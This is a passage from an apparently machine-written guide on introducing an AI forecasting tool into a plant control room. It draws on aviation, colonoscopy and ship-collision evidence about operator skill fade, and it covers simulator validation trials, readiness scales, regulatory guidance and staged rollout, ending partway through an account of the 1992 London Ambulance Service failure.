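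The trouble began when the crew decided to move thrust control from the helmsman, who was also steering, to another station. Naval Safety Command's lessons-learned sheet, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, criticises the decision to do this in a congested waterway. During the change, the crew accidentally transferred steering as well. The helmsman could no longer steer and thought the system had failed, but the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was available throughout. The system was in a backup manual mode that lacked the usual safeguard against an unintended transfer.

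Two further problems turned the ship towards the tanker. The port and starboard throttles were at different settings, so the thrust was unbalanced. Then the after steering station, which is away from the bridge, briefly applied a significant amount of port rudder. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*, the crew also failed to follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which required them to tell nearby vessels.

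In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB said that the written procedures on the bridge would not have helped, because they did not describe how to transfer control between stations. It also found that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* explains that people can see and feel the position of a mechanical throttle, but a touch-screen gives them less feedback. However, the NTSB attributed the probable cause to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

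The NTSB made seven recommendations, including one to apply established design principles when modernising such systems. Professional Mariner reports that the Navy decided to replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in the summer of 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that a Navy survey had found that crews preferred physical throttles.

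Mechanical throttles make a mismatch easier to spot, but crews still have to learn how to transfer steering. The case combined a difficult design, poor training and inadequate procedures, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It does suggest an exercise that the Berlin experiments did not include, in which the trainer moves control of the steam to an unexpected place, such as the tool or the field panel, and the operator has to find it and get it back. Crews should practise this, and make routine transfers on the live plant, when nothing else is going on.

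### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected the skill of controlling a process by hand to fade without use. Later evidence from aviation suggests that the skill of working out what is happening fades more easily.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make, switched off. Yet the pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. During the arrival phase without these aids, they went off course on one of 48 occasions and strayed from their assigned altitude on five, compared with one when the autopilot was flying.

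The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer. None had recently practised this, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but the pilots made the more serious errors when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

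The experimenters also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five then strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning, and half of the pilots triggered it at least four times.

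Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they did no better than the other pilots on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, which would fit the Berlin finding that people improve at what they have practised. A plant should therefore vary its exercises and include some failures the operators have not seen before.

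Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. Following what the automation is doing may help preserve these skills, but weaker pilots may also be more prone to distraction. The researchers did not test the pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study shows where they were weak but not how much automation had weakened them. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe gives better evidence of forgetting. After four months without flying, pilots retained their hand-eye skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

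When the operator practises running the column manually, she therefore has to hide the tool's forecast and work out for herself where the column is heading, as well as turn the steam valve. If she turns the valve with the forecast still on the screen, she is practising only the part she is least likely to forget.

### Unaided detection after using AI

The pilots used conventional automation. The best-known evidence on skill loss with a machine-learning tool comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

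Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether it used the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

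The fall may not be a loss of skill, because the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the examinations were done. The centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest, which could happen by chance if those rates had been unusually high.

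The doctors' results with the AI are a further reason for doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, which is better than their unaided rate at the time but no better than their unaided rate of 28.4% before the tool arrived. If the AI helped and the patients were similar, one would expect a higher rate than before. Perhaps the doctors' skill had fallen so far that the AI only partly made up for it, or perhaps something else lowered detection both with and without the AI. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

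In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". They think doctors may be shifting effort from spotting polyps to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without the AI and separate scores for work with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team described their study as hypothesis-generating.

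A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
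| When they worked without AI | Before its introduction, and afterwards on randomly assigned dates | Before its introduction, and after its removal |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial did not exactly replicate the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. Their estimate for experienced doctors makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. An operator whose tool fails mid-shift is in a situation more like that of the Polish doctors, so the Norwegian trial is only partly reassuring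 for a control room.

The trial also tested whether people learn from the AI while they use it. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose to 39.5% with the AI. When they later worked without it, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, after adjustment for differences between patients. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for doctors who trained with AI, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors. A plant should not assume that new recruits will learn to forecast purity by watching the tool do it.

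The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study by Okumura and others that also found no decline in unaided detection. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

Skill loss from AI tools is therefore unproven. Regular practice without the tool is still a sensible precaution, because the aviation evidence also suggests skill loss and a plant that waits for proof may discover the loss during a failure. Scores from this practice would also show whether the plant's own operators are getting worse.

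### A practice schedule and its cost

Suppose five operators share the column post, which the plant staffs around the clock in two twelve-hour shifts. Each works 146 shifts a year. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Practice | How often | What the plant scores | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes down her own purity forecast before seeing the tool's | Five minutes every shift | Gap between her forecast and the laboratory result | 61 |
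| Operator runs the column by hand with the forecast hidden | One hour, twice a month | Minutes off target, and number of steam corrections | 150 |
| Simulator session with several kinds of tool failure | Two hours every three months | Time to notice, independent checks made, false advice accepted | 100 |
| Simulator rehearsal of a night without the tool, including a change of feed | Four hours once a year | Whether she keeps up during the worst hour | 40 |
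| Total | | | 351 |

In the earlier example, an hour of trimming by hand took 15 minutes more of the operator's time than watching the tool do it, and a colleague should stand by for the full hour. Each hour of manual control therefore adds 1.25 hours of staff time, 24 times a year for each of five operators. Each simulator session takes two hours of the operator's time and three of the trainer's, including preparation. The annual rehearsal takes four hours from each of them.

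Practice takes about 70 staff hours a year per operator. If the tool saves two and a half hours on every shift, as in the earlier example, it saves 1,825 hours a year, and practice uses about a fifth of that. But the savings are spread in small amounts over every shift, while simulator work takes each operator away from the column for 12 hours a year. The plant has to roster a replacement for those hours, and it won't have one available if it has already used the whole saving to cut staff.

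No study cited here establishes how often control-room operators need to practise. The three-month interval is a cautious choice based on the pilots whose cognitive skills had deteriorated after four months. US rules let pilots go six months without flying on instruments before they lose the right to do so, compared with almost two years for flying by sight without passengers. The twice-monthly hour is a judgement, and the plant should adjust it based on operators' scores. If operators do as well after four weeks as after two, the plant can halve the frequency. If their own forecasts get steadily worse, they should practise more often, but only after the plant has checked that the feed has not become harder to predict.

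The plant should keep these scores separate from the results operators achieve with the tool. A good tool could improve purity every month while the operators' own forecasts get worse, and a combined figure would hide this. The plant should also avoid using the scores for discipline, since operators who fear a bad score may look at the tool's forecast before writing their own.

Operators should practise manual control on the live plant during steady running, with a laboratory technician on duty and a second operator available. The shift supervisor should be able to cancel a session but should then record a new date, because staff at a busy plant can otherwise postpone it indefinitely. Steady running is also the easiest condition to control, so operators need a simulator to practise handling feed changes and pump failures. The simulator need not be elaborate. Casner and colleagues cite good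 evidence that computer-based simulators may be effective for maintaining cognitive skills, and replaying recorded plant data on an ordinary computer would be a cheap way to start.

The training schedule also needs exceptions. An operator returning from three months' leave should do a simulator session before she works alone, and a new recruit should run the column by hand until she is competent before she starts using the tool. If a new version of the tool makes different errors, everyone needs new examples, even if they trained recently.

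## Testing whether operators and tool are ready for service

After operators are trained, the plant needs to test whether they and the tool can do the job together, including when the tool fails. It is worth first running the tool on stored data and measuring the percentage of its forecasts that were right, because a tool that does badly on old records should go no further. A project team may offer this result as proof of readiness, but no operators take part in the test, so it can't show how they would work with the tool or handle its failures.

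### What accuracy on stored data leaves out

Operators catch some errors and follow others, so the harm depends on which errors a tool makes as well as how many. Take two invented forecasting tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts per 1,000 | 50 | 80 |
| When they occur | At any time | Almost always in the hour after a change of feed |
| Share that operators catch | 20% | 75% |
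| Wrong forecasts that operators follow | 40 | 20 |

Tool B is less accurate, but its errors come when operators expect them and check. A test on stored data measures only the first row, so it would favour tool A.

Stored data also tend to be more complete and accurate than live data. By the time someone assembles last year's records, the late laboratory results have arrived and an engineer has removed the readings from a broken sensor. In live use, the tool has to forecast without those results and with the bad readings, a problem that shadow running can expose.

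Shadow running cannot show how the tool will change what operators do. Last year, operators trimmed the steam on their own judgement, often before a change of feed. If they now wait for a recommendation, the column will spend time in conditions that the records hardly cover, and the tool may forecast those poorly. The only way to find out is to let operators act on the tool's output, and a simulator is the safest place to start.

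### Readiness of the equipment and of its users

Engineers often describe the maturity of equipment using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA. In September 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), the American National Standards Institute approved a matching scale of human readiness levels, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. Steelman and Handley (2021), in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, describe it as a simple scale for evaluating and tracking whether a technology is ready for safe and effective human use. In simplified form, the two scales compare as follows:

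| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Researchers have observed the relevant human abilities and behaviour |
| 2 | Developers have a concept and a use for it | Developers have human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Experiments support the concept | Developers have set requirements for human performance |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Models and tests of single tasks have compared design options |
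| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | People have tried prototypes in simulations of part of the job |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | People have used the mature design in a realistic simulator or setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational setting | Representative users have tested the design in the operational setting |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | Representative users have tested the finished system in operations, and it has approval |
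| 9 | The system has worked in service | People have used it successfully across its full range of conditions, and someone monitors their performance |

Each level for technology has a matching level for people. At level 4, for example, Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* pairs laboratory tests of components with laboratory studies of how people might use them. The column tool might be at level 8 for technology, because the software is finished and accurate, but only at level 4 for people, because operators have tried just a few screens. A gap that large is a good warning that the tool is being introduced too fast.

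The Applied Physics Laboratory describes US Army equipment that was not ready for people to use. Investigators found that the analysis of users' tasks was incomplete, important functions were hard to use, and nobody had considered what users could physically and mentally manage.

Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard for human readiness levels defines the levels but gives no process for producing the data, so it relies on each organisation's own policies. Two plants could both claim level 6 when only one had ever made the tool fail in front of a crew, so anyone who receives a rating should ask to see the trial that produced it. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, extend the scale to AI and report that the US Department of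 Defense was in the process of adopting the standard.

### Integrated validation in nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives more detailed guidance on the trial itself in NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), which its staff use to review how companies design control rooms. Earlier checks establish whether the displays contain what each task requires and follow design guidelines. Crews then operate the complete design, with its actual displays, procedures and staffing, on a realistic simulator. This step is called integrated system validation.

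The participants have to resemble the plant's future crews, so members of the design team do not qualify. The scenarios cover normal operation, accidents, heavy workload, and failures of instruments and displays. The company chooses some measures in advance as pass-or-fail criteria and uses others to diagnose problems. If a crew fails any of the criteria, the company has to resolve the problem before calling the design validated.

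Choosing the criteria before the trial protects the result from pressure to launch. After a disappointing trial, a team with a launch date to meet can usually find some measure on which the crews did well.

The 2012 guide concerns nuclear plants and was not written with learned models in mind, but other plants can use its method on a smaller scale.

### A simulator trial for the column tool

Before the trial, the plant freezes the version of the tool, chooses failures from its takeover plan and writes down the pass criteria. It then recruits ordinary shift crews, at night-shift staffing levels, who have had only the planned training. People who helped develop the tool cannot stand in for these crews because they know too much about its weaknesses.

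The organiser assigns crews at random to work with or without the tool, after balancing the groups for experience. Both groups get the same amount of practice on the simulator. Each crew then works through four sessions:

| Session | Crews with the tool | Comparison crews |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load, one hour | The tool works properly | The same conditions, with steam control by hand |
| Peak load, one hour | Feed changes and telephone calls arrive together, and forecasts are poor, as they would be in service | The same feed changes and calls |
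| Unannounced tool failure | A thermometer starts to read falsely, and the forecast looks fine while the product becomes impure | The same false reading, without a forecast |
| Plant fault and tool outage together | The return pump stops and the tool switches off | The return pump stops |

The first two sessions measure how much the tool helps when it is working. They also give crews time to start relying on it, because a failure in the first five minutes would come when they are most suspicious of it. In the third session, the tool fails, and nobody warns the crew or hints that anything is wrong. The observers wait until the crew has recovered or the simulated product is badly out of specification.

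The comparison group shows whether the tool caused a poor result. Suppose eight of 20 crews with the tool fail to notice the false thermometer. If eight of the 20 crews without it also fail, the plant has a problem with its thermometers that the tool has not made worse. If only one crew without the tool fails, the tool has probably made crews less watchful.

The comparison is unreliable when the groups are small or the difference is modest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 50%, a plant would need about 40 crews in each group. A plant with five column operators could pool its trial with other sites buying the same tool. It could also have each operator do one of the first two sessions with the tool and the other without it, with half the operators starting with the tool. That would allow a fair comparison of workload, but not of how crews respond to a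 first failure.

Crews on a simulator know they are in a test, so they are probably more alert than they would be at three in the morning, and the results are likely to overstate how well they would perform in service. A learned tool may also behave differently on simulated readings, which are often cleaner than real ones. Engineers should compare its error rates on the simulator and in shadow running before they trust the trial. Replaying recorded data avoids the problem of unrealistic readings, but the recorded readings do not change when the operator moves the steam valve.

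### Measuring awareness, workload and time

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, for simulators. The simulation freezes at an unexpected moment, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions about the situation. In the column trial, the researcher might ask how far open the steam valve is, why the upper temperature is rising and what the purity will be in 20 minutes. These questions cover the three levels of situation awareness. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's data, so feeling confident is not enough to score well.

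However, blanking the screen tests memory, and an experienced operator may sensibly leave a number on the display and look it up when she needs it. The questions can also alert the crew to what to watch. If the researcher asks about the thermometer during the third session, the crew may check it only because of the question. The plant should therefore put the freezes in other sessions, or wait until the crew has detected the failure or missed its chance to do so.

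Another method, SPAM, avoids freezes by asking questions while the work continues. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues used it in a simulated process plant for *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024). Some participants found the questions intrusive, particularly when they were short of time or facing many alarms. The researchers thought SPAM gave better insight than SAGAT, but did not use SAGAT in this experiment.

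The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. After a session, the operator rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with her effort, her frustration and how well she thinks she did. The researcher averages the six ratings, sometimes weighting them by their importance to the task. The form takes a few minutes, but a single score for a long session can miss the period of highest workload. Short ratings during the session, like those Griffiths and colleagues collected, show that peak better.

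A low workload score can be a bad sign, because an operator who has not noticed that the tool has failed may find the work easy and rate her own performance highly. The plant should interpret the scores alongside a record of what happened.

Detection time runs from the start of the failure until the crew shows that it has noticed, for example by checking a second thermometer. Recovery time runs until the process is back in a safe condition. These measures are the closest to what matters in running the plant, but crews that never notice the failure have no detection time. If seven of ten crews notice after an average of four minutes and three never do, reporting only the average is badly misleading. Plant staff should report how many crews noticed before the deadline, then those crews' detection times. Recovery time depends on how quickly the column responds as well as on what the crew does,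 so it is an imperfect measure of the crew's performance.

### How many crews are enough

A crew that has seen the tool fail will watch for it to happen again. In the Berlin experiment on training, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that occurred without an alarm, but only 22% overlooked the second. Each crew can therefore be tested on a first failure only once. Staging ten failures with each of three crews gives 30 results, but 27 of them come from crews that were already suspicious. The later failures still help to find weak displays and procedures. Crews also talk to each other, so the plant should run the trials close together and ask participants to keep the details to themselves.

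Suppose 30 crews face their first failure and all of them notice it. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* crews is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 30 crews, the bound is 9.5%. A perfect result is therefore still compatible with crews missing almost one failure in ten.

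| Crews tested, with no misses | Miss rate still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 30 crews misses the failure, the bound rises to about 15%. The calculation assumes that the crews are typical of those who will use the tool and that one crew's result does not influence another's. It applies only to the failure tested, so 30 successes with a blank screen do not show whether crews would notice a plausible false forecast.

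Hardly any plant could find 300 crews to test, but a plant can make a missed failure less dangerous by adding an independent alarm, which engineers can test 300 times far more easily. Suppose the alarm fails to sound in at most 1% of failures, and crews without an alarm miss at most 10%. If these misses are independent, the alarm and the crew will both miss the same failure in at most one case in 1,000. The real figure may be higher, because crews used to a reliable alarm may check less themselves.

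### An experiment with alarms, procedures and AI

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran an experiment comparing an AI tool with simpler improvements to a control room. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Beforehand, they watched a short video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training (*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, 2024).

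Participants were in four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and alarms without priorities. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and the AI tool. The tool detected faults early and recommended a shortened procedure for the situation.

All participants went through three scenarios in the same order. In the first, the pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup while regulating a pump. In the third, a temperature control failed and set off a flood of alarms, and they had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

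*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 87 of the participants. In the first two scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and had fewer alarms. In the second, the AI group also set the pump more accurately and had less serious consequences. In the third, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

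The AI group did not fail significantly less often than the on-screen group in any scenario. Alarm prioritisation was the only addition that significantly reduced failures, in the third scenario. The researchers ran nearly 100 comparisons, so a few would probably look significant by chance, and this result was not especially strong (p = 0.034). The AI group's faster times in the first two scenarios are much less likely to be due to chance.

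Some of that speed may have come from the early warning alone. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which uses the same simulator, explains that the AI panel named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. A comparison group given an equally early alarm but no advice would have shown how much the recommendations added.

The researchers also built two statistical models to predict who would succeed. These disagree about the third scenario:

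| Group | Success in scenario 3, Bayesian network | Success in scenario 3, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms without priorities, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI tool | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other. The logistic regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity, which would bias its estimates towards steady improvement from the first group to the fourth. This makes it weak evidence that the AI tool helped in the hardest scenario. Reaction time did not help predict failure in either model, so a plant should not treat a fast first action as a success.

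The main limitation for anyone planning to introduce a tool is that all the staged faults were in plant equipment. The researchers do not describe making the AI tool stop or give wrong advice. Like the nuclear study discussed earlier, the experiment therefore tests how people handle a plant fault while the tool is working, and cannot show how they cope when the tool itself fails. The participants also had little experience and used the tool for less than an hour.

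The researchers' notes on what went wrong are more relevant to incomplete integration. Several participants did not notice the AI tool's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Others tried to follow the suggestions and the on-screen procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI tool. The researchers did not report how many participants had each problem, but their observations show how a useful tool can fail to help if it duplicates existing procedures. In a separate incident, a participant trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same colour.

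In a related paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) concluded that the AI tool could improve performance and reduce workload, but that situation awareness might fall as operators came to depend on it. This fits earlier research on automation. The groups' awareness scores should be compared with caution, though, because two of the three SPAM questions were different for the AI group. The AI group had to explain the tool's suggestions, while the others had to explain the alarms. A trial that compares awareness between groups should use the same questions about the plant for everyone.

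### The December 2025 guidance

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's Cyber Security Centre, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It gives advice on introducing AI into operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, and recommends testing in three stages. An organisation starts on equipment set aside for testing, where simple simulations allow quick changes. It then moves to a more realistic system that is still separate from production and may include real hardware. It should put the AI into production only after enough testing on that system, and should continue testing in production.

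The guidance warns that staff may lose manual skills or misinterpret the AI's output. It recommends teaching them how to check that output against other sources, such as temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses, and what to do when it is wrong. Organisations should also write clear procedures for ordinary work and for incidents.

The agencies want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend setting performance and safety thresholds for when to do so, and updating existing safety and incident plans with steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

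This advice is sensible and addresses machine learning directly, but its testing section is about equipment and software. It does not describe a trial with crews or suggest how many should take part. In its worked example, an AI tool for maintaining a generator has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve equipment effectiveness by 10%. The tool must also give few false alarms, but none of the success measures concerns what staff do when it is wrong. The guidance is voluntary, and a plant that follows it still has to add the human trial itself.

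### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these precautions will become legal duties for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely.

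Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who must telephone a manager before switching the tool off arguably lacks that authority. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

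The high-risk list includes safety components used in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A grid operator's tool could therefore qualify as high-risk, depending on what it does. A chemical plant's column tool is not on the list, but it might qualify under the separate rules for AI in regulated products.

The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Organisations that introduce a tool before then will have to decide how much of this to do early. Neither article specifies how many crews to test or what miss rate is acceptable, so an organisation could meet the wording with a well-designed stop button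 and a training record. A trial would give much better evidence that its operators can do what Article 14 describes.

### Pass and fail criteria

The plant should agree on its criteria before the trial and have someone outside the project team judge the results. One failure is enough to keep the tool out of service, or to restrict it to tasks that the failure does not affect. Good results elsewhere should not compensate for it, and neither should a launch date. For the column tool, the page might look like this:

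| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on live data | Errors stay within the agreed limit, including in the hour after a change of feed | Only the overall average meets the limit |
| Participants | Ordinary crews at night staffing, after the planned training | The trial relied on developers, trainers or extra staff |
| Normal load | Purity is at least as good as in crews without the tool | Purity is worse |
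| Peak load | Every crew completes its essential tasks | Any crew drops an essential task |
| Awareness | After an hour in automatic mode, operators know the tool's mode, the valve position and where the column is heading | Any operator is wrong about who or what controls the steam |
| First silent failure | Every crew notices in time, and tested independent protection covers the miss rate that the trial cannot rule out | Any crew misses it, or safety depends on crews alone |
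| Wrong advice | Operators reject every recommendation that would cause harm | The plant counted only the total of correct decisions |
| Takeover time | The slowest crew finishes within the time available | Only the average crew does |
| Switching off | Every operator can stop the tool and confirm that she controls the valve | Any operator needs help |
| Fallback | A night crew manages the worst hour without the tool | The crew needs someone who would not be on site |
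| Version | The version entering service is the one in the trial | Someone has changed the tool, its data or its display since the trial |

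## Bringing the tool into service in stages

Once the tool and its crews have passed their trial, the plant has to decide how quickly to depend on them. Introducing the tool in stages lets people find problems while they can still work the old way. It also means maintaining both ways of working for a while, and an organisation in a hurry will want to cut that period short.

### Five ways to start

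A careful introduction usually combines several of these methods, beginning with shadow running.

| Method | What happens | What it reveals | Double work | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The tool runs on live data, out of operators' sight | Late or faulty data, and accuracy in current conditions | Almost none for operators, some for engineers | First, for any tool that learned from data |
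| Parallel running | Operators work the old way and compare their decisions with the tool's | Disagreements, confusing displays, time needed for checking | The most, because operators do part of the job twice | When errors are costly and extra staff are available |
| Limited pilot | One crew, unit or task relies on the tool | How operators behave when the advice counts | Coordination with units that still work the old way | When one unit can change without the others and return quickly |
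| Phased expansion | More units start using the tool, a few at a time | Differences between units, and the load on support staff | Two ways of working, often for months | When many units or sites will use the tool |
| Single-day replacement | Everyone changes at once | All the problems together, with nothing to compare them with | Little beforehand, a lot if it goes wrong | When old and new cannot coexist and crews have rehearsed going back |

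Shadow running on the column might show that the night laboratory enters its results in one batch at six in the morning. Engineers can fix that before anyone relies on the forecasts.

In parallel running, the operator trims the steam by hand and records what the tool would have done. This might take five minutes in a quiet hour, which she can spare. In the hour after a change of feed, she already has 55 minutes of work, so she doesn't have time for a comparison that would take ten. A second person should do it at busy times, because skipping it would lose the results the plant most needs. As in her forecasting practice, the operator should write down her own setting before she sees the tool's, or the two will seem to agree more than they really do.

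Operators first act on the tool's advice in real work during a limited pilot, and the results depend on where the plant runs it. A pilot with keen volunteers on the easiest column will probably produce good results that can't be repeated elsewhere. Starting on the hardest column puts more at risk while operators know the tool least. A reasonable compromise is to start on an easy unit and require results from a difficult one before the whole plant adopts the tool.

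During a phased expansion, an operator may run one column with the tool and another without it. She then has to remember which valve she controls, and she may get this wrong when she is busy. It's safer to switch everything on one operator's desk at the same time. Each phase also adds work for support staff, who have to answer beginners' questions from the new unit while still dealing with faults reported from earlier ones.

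Replacing a system in a single day is sometimes unavoidable. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, all drivers had to change at the same time. Few control-room tools require this. Organisations are more likely to choose a single day because running two systems is expensive, or because someone has announced a date.

### How long each stage should last

The number of difficult cases in a stage is more important than its length in weeks, which is what project plans usually specify. If the column changes feed three times a week, a four-week pilot covers 12 changes. Even if the tool makes no serious error in those 12, the formula from the crew trials gives a 95% upper bound of 22% for the error rate per change. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 changes without a serious error, or about 20 weeks.

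Recorded data can supply more feed changes for shadow running, but not for a pilot, where the plant is also studying how the operator responds. Some conditions also depend on the season. If colder cooling water affects the column in winter, a pilot that runs from April to June won't show the effect. The plant may reasonably expand the tool's use anyway, but it should treat the first winter as another trial and put an extra operator on the roster.

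### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

The *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes a switch from paper to a computer system that was made in a single day and went badly wrong. Control-room staff used to write each emergency call on a paper form and find the address on a map. A conveyor belt carried the form to colleagues, who chose an ambulance in one of three areas of London. The new system was meant to track the ambulances, choose one and send instructions to its crew, mostly without human help. It was conventional software that did not learn from data.

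The service had planned to start using the system in January 1992, but the system wasn't ready. Over the following months, staff used parts of it, such as computerised call-taking with printed forms, and had repeated problems. On 26 October, managers put the full system into use across London. At the same time, they merged the three areas, rearranged the control room and took away the paper. Staff sat in unfamiliar positions, away from the colleagues who used to help them solve problems.

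The list of known faults had 81 entries that day. Nobody had tested the backup server. Much of the training had taken place before the original launch date, so people had forgotten some of it.

The system needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. When this information was wrong, the software sent two ambulances to one patient or chose one that was too far away. Each problem produced a message for staff to deal with. The messages arrived faster than staff could clear them, and older ones scrolled off the screen. Callers who were still waiting rang again. Frustrated crews used the radio more and did not always press the buttons that reported their status, so the system's information got worse.

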